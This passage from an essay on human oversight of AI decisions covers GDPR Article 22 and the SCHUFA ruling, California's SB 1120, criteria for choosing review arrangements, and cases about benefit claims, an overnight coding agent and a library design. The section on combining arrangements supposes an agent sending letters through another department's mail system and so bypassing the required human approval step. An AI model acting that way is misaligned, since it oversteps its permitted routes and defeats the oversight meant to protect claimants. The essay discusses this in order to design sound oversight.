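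The word "solely" leaves a loophole in Article 22. If an official clicks "confirm" on each refusal an AI system recommends, the authority can say that a person made the decision. The applicant may then lose the article's protection and a related right to information about how the system works. Other laws may still allow an appeal, but the applicant will know less about what to appeal against.

The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked to see the data and to have some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

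In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Under a narrower reading of "decision", nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score.

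An organisation therefore can't always escape Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner quickly said the ruling was relevant to AI, because AI systems often prepare decisions much as credit agencies do. But the ruling gives no figure for "strongly". The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do. The result might be different if reviewers rejected one recommendation in five.

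How often reviewers agree with the AI is also a poor test of whether they really reviewed its output, as it was for the coding agent's permission prompts. Britain's data protection regulator insists that human input be "meaningful", but Wilson and colleagues find that organisations rarely explain how they will achieve this.

Article 22 may change. In March, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a ban with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, dropped that change. The Council agreed its position on the wider package in October. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, and the two must then negotiate.

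In medical insurance, California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids an insurer's software to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that judgment, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The ban does not mention approvals, so insurers appear to remain free to automate them. The law is more specific than a requirement for "human involvement" because it states who must decide and what they must consider. It still can't ensure that a physician with two minutes for each case gives the patient enough thought.

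### Seven questions

Within such limits, an organisation can choose an arrangement by asking seven questions about the work.

- Can anyone undo an error? If not, a person should approve the action first, or the AI should have no means of taking it.
- How fast does an error do harm? This sets the time that a monitor has to respond.
- How many decisions are there? If there are more than people have time to check, they can see only selected cases.
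- Who is better at the task alone? If it is the AI, a reviewer may well lower average accuracy, as the pooled experiments found.
- How cheaply can someone check an output? Running a test takes a minute, whereas checking a legal opinion can take as long as writing one.
- Does anyone know the goal at the start? A person who can't yet say what they want has no standard to approve against, which favours co-creation.
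- Do people need to keep the skill? If so, they should regularly do some of the work themselves, even if that is slower.

The first three questions can rule out arrangements. Human-on-the-loop monitoring fails if an error does permanent harm before anyone can respond. Human-in-the-loop review fails if the decision can't wait, or if there are far more decisions than people can examine. If both fail, the organisation has to limit in advance what the system can do, or leave the work to people. The other four questions help choose among the remaining arrangements.

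Wulf and colleagues use a shorter list for customer service: task complexity, operational risk and system reliability. Reliability alone is not enough, since a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time can still delete the only copy of a database. Weiss looks instead at the knowledge a task needs. Delegation suits well-understood, self-contained tasks, co-creation suits tasks that need several perspectives, and step-by-step instruction suits tasks where the know-how is still in an expert's head. This assumes that the user is expert enough to judge the AI's work. A beginner who delegates a well-understood task may not notice that the result is wrong.

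### Three cases

The table applies the seven questions to an office that refuses housing benefit claims, a hotel chain whose coding agent maintains its software overnight, and a town that wants a new library.

| Question | Refusing a benefit claim | Overnight maintenance | Designing a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo an error? | Partly | Yes for code, no for lost data | Yes on paper, no once built |
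| How fast does it do harm? | Days or weeks | Seconds | Months or years |
| How many decisions? | Hundreds a week | Hundreds a night | A few large, many small |
| Who is better alone? | AI on routine claims, officials on odd ones | Probably the agent | Neither |
| How cheap is a check? | About 15 minutes | Minutes, with tests | Cheap for loads, hard for comfort |
| Is the goal known? | Yes, the law sets it | Yes | No |
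| Do people need the skill? | Yes, for appeals | Yes, for breakdowns | Yes |

A back payment can correct a wrongly refused benefit claim, but it does not give a family back the flat they lost in the meantime. That harm takes weeks, so a person has time to check a claim before the office refuses it. But if the office receives 1,000 claims a week and each check takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes 250 hours. If the AI proposes to refuse 150, checking only those takes 37.5 hours, about one official's week.

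Suppose 12 of those 150 refusals are wrong. An official who corrects 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the correct refusals would rightly approve claims from about seven families and wrongly approve about four other claims. That seems worth a week's work. The best arrangement is therefore for the AI to approve clear claims while an official checks a sample, and for a person to decide every refusal after reading the evidence.

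Two answers in the table conflict here. The AI may be better at routine claims, which is a reason to leave those claims to it. But officials who see only the AI's proposed refusals may lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. The office could have each official decide twenty random claims a week from scratch, which would take five hours. The office could also use those decisions as an independent check on the AI.

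The agent does maintenance overnight, updating software packages and repairing failing tests while the developers sleep. Human-on-the-loop monitoring would be of little use, because an agent can delete bookings in a second and nobody is watching at 3 a.m. Human-in-the-loop approval of each command would stop the work at the first prompt. The hotel therefore has to rely on limits. The agent works on a copy of the code and has no access to live data, and a developer approves the finished changes in the morning.

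Waiting can also be dangerous. If a supplier publishes an urgent security fix at midnight, holding it until eight o'clock leaves the hotel exposed for eight hours, but installing it at once might break the booking page. The developers can settle this beforehand by letting the agent install security fixes from named suppliers, provided that tests pass and the agent can restore the old version automatically, while all other changes wait. The developers have then approved a rule instead of each command, and somebody should check later whether the rule was a good one.

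Co-creation fits projects whose requirements nobody could write down at the start. Suppose a town council knows little more than that it wants a library on the site of an old bus depot. An architect and an AI might begin with a quiet reading room on the ground floor. The first drawings show that the only entrance would close at six, and the architect realises that the building needs to work as a meeting place after the library shuts. The AI moves the stairs and toilets so that one half can stay open, which raises the question of who will lock up.

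Some parts of the design do have a known standard. The floor must carry the weight of the shelves, and a structural engineer can check the AI's calculations against the building code. The engineer should not have worked on the drawings, so co-creation and independent review need different people here. The council should also ask residents what they want before it shows them any AI drawings, since the first suggestion may narrow what people think of.

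### Combining arrangements in one workflow

A single job can need all three arrangements in turn. If the rules on rent change, the benefits office has to recalculate payments for 12,000 households.

Officials and the AI first co-create a plan. The AI applies the new rule to a few hundred old cases and finds that it gives odd results for people who moved in the middle of a month. The officials had not thought of these people, and decide to count days. The AI then finds 40 households that would receive less under the day count than either month's payment, so the officials change the rule again.

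The system then recalculates all the payments in a draft while an official monitors the totals. No changes reach households at this stage, so monitoring is safe even if the official is slow to react. The planning also shows what to watch for, so an alert could go off if more than 5 per cent of payments in one district fall, or if a tenancy is of a type that nobody discussed.

Sending the money and the letters is hard to undo, so an official must approve it. Nobody can read all 12,000 calculations, but the official can check a random 100. Even if those contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, or 360 households. The office could therefore require individual approval for any payment that falls by more than a fifth, approve the rest based on the sample, and send them in batches. Starting with a batch of 300 would give people a few days to ring up and complain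 before the other letters go out.

Wulf and colleagues use the term "human-in-the-process" for a mostly automatic workflow that always stops at a fixed human step. This step does not depend on the AI noticing that it needs help, but designers have to know beforehand which steps are dangerous. An agent that finds a new way to send letters, such as through another department's mail system, would bypass the human step unless the office had also blocked that route.

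### When to change the arrangement

Weiss describes how people can move from instruction to delegation. An expert works closely with the AI, learns how to specify the task, and then hands it over. But Weiss also cites Raisch and Krakowski, who studied automation in management and argued that automated solutions fail when conditions change, so people have to work closely with the AI again.

The benefits office should send cases back to officials when the law changes, a new version of the model is introduced or an unfamiliar group of claimants appears, until someone has checked how well the system handles the change. It should do the same after a severe error or a rise in successful appeals. If officials start missing the errors that the office plants in their queue, the office should give each official fewer cases or improve its automatic checks, because adding more approvals won't help.

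More autonomy requires evidence about the AI itself. An official's record of approving 99 per cent of its proposals is not enough, for the same reason that agreement is a poor test under Article 22. The office should compare the AI's proposals with decisions by officials who have not seen them. Rare errors take a long time to rule out. If *n* cases contain no severe error, then with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is below about

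*3 / n*

The office would need about 3,000 proposed refusals in a row without one that is disastrously wrong to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. At 150 a week, that would take 20 weeks. Switching to a new model would restart the count, at least partly.

It makes sense to reduce an AI system's autonomy quickly on suspicion of a problem and increase it slowly on evidence that it is reliable, as long as the office plans for the delays that reducing it can cause. If 1,000 claims a week suddenly go back to officials who can handle 300, families wait months for money they are owed. The office needs either spare staff or a plan for which claims come first.

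When control passes between a person and an AI, whoever takes over needs to know what the other has finished, what is half done, why the other stopped and what will happen if nobody responds. They also need enough time, which the operator in the Uber car did not have. Until a named official accepts the case, the system should hold it in a state that does little harm, for example by continuing an existing payment. A message to a shared inbox is not enough, because everyone who sees it may assume that a colleague has taken the case.

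The office can also hand claims over to the system one kind at a time. It might start with tenants who have one job and a standard lease, cap the payments the system can make alone, and leave claims from self-employed people to officials.

One way to check whether the change was justified is to send claims of the same kind at random through either the old arrangement or the new one. Officials who don't know which arrangement handled each claim then recheck a sample from both. This is better than comparing this year with last year, which can mislead because other things change too, as the Polish colonoscopy study showed. Appeals can't replace the recheck, since many people with a good case never appeal.

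This takes a lot of staff time if the difference is small. The office would have to recheck about 3,800 claims in each group to reliably tell an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 3 per cent. At 15 minutes per claim, the two groups would take 1,900 hours. Most offices will have to settle for detecting large differences and looking closely at every severe error. They should decide in advance what result would make them return to the old arrangement, or they will find reasons to keep the new one whatever the result.

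### Whether some decisions need a person regardless of accuracy

Some people think that certain decisions need a person even if the AI would make fewer mistakes, and EU law partly supports this view. The Court of Justice of the EU described Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. The article makes no exception for accurate systems, but the Court explained its purpose by pointing to risks such as discrimination, which a better system might reduce.

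One reason is dignity. Credit scoring rests on the assumption that a person will behave like others with similar characteristics. A family about to lose its home may reasonably want someone to consider the particulars of its case and understand what losing a home means. An official with two minutes and a full queue doesn't do this either, so if dignity requires real attention, a nominal reviewer is not enough. Wilson and colleagues mention Eggert's work on weapons, which finds problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility with the popular idea of "meaningful human control", and they see the same problems in healthcare and finance.

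Another reason is accountability, since a person can give reasons and answer for them. But the person who clicks "refuse" is often not the one who should answer for the decision. As the Detroit arrest showed, front-line staff can be blamed for a system their superiors chose. It may be better to direct complaints to a named senior official who answers for the system's whole record than to fifty clerks who each answer for a few hundred clicks.

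The argument from appeal is the strongest of the three, but it supports a narrower conclusion. A right of appeal requires a person with the power to change the result, but that person can review an automated decision after it is made, as Article 22 allows. The claimant then has to appeal, and may be ill or may not know that an appeal is possible. When a refusal could make someone lose their home, that is a good reason to have a person review it before it takes effect.

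The opposing view is that a reviewer who lowers accuracy harms people for the sake of a principle. If an AI reading scans would miss 20 cancers in 10,000 patients, and a doctor's review raises that to 30, ten more people lose the chance of early treatment. They did not agree to this, and it is hard to see how it respects their dignity. Anyone who still wants a human to decide should be willing to say how many extra errors they would accept.

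This objection has less force against a person who reviews only refusals. Suppose the benefits office improves its system until only 3 of the 150 proposed refusals are wrong. The same official now corrects about two and wrongly grants about four, so total errors rise from three to between five and six. But every error the official adds is in a claimant's favour, and taxpayers bear the cost unless the office later demands the money back. Errors added under California's rule also favour the patient, as long as physicians examine only the care that the software would have refused. But a reviewer who overturns a correct scan result can hurt the patient whether that result was positive or negative.

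Accuracy also means less where there is no right answer to compare with. A tenant's income can be checked against a limit, but judging whether a family's hardship is "exceptional" partly means choosing how generous to be. A system that matches past officials' judgements 98 per cent of the time has only learned their habits. The case for a human decision is stronger for such choices, since somebody has to be responsible for them. The pattern of errors matters too, because fifty officials make scattered mistakes, while one system may wrongly refuse everyone who is paid irregularly. That is worse for that group even if there are fewer errors in total.

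For decisions with a clear right answer, people can take part without being able to make the result worse. A hospital could let the AI read the scan, then have a doctor explain the result, answer questions and order a second reading if the patient disputes it. This would give patients most of what they need from a doctor at that moment, though it would not satisfy someone who believes a human must make the diagnosis.
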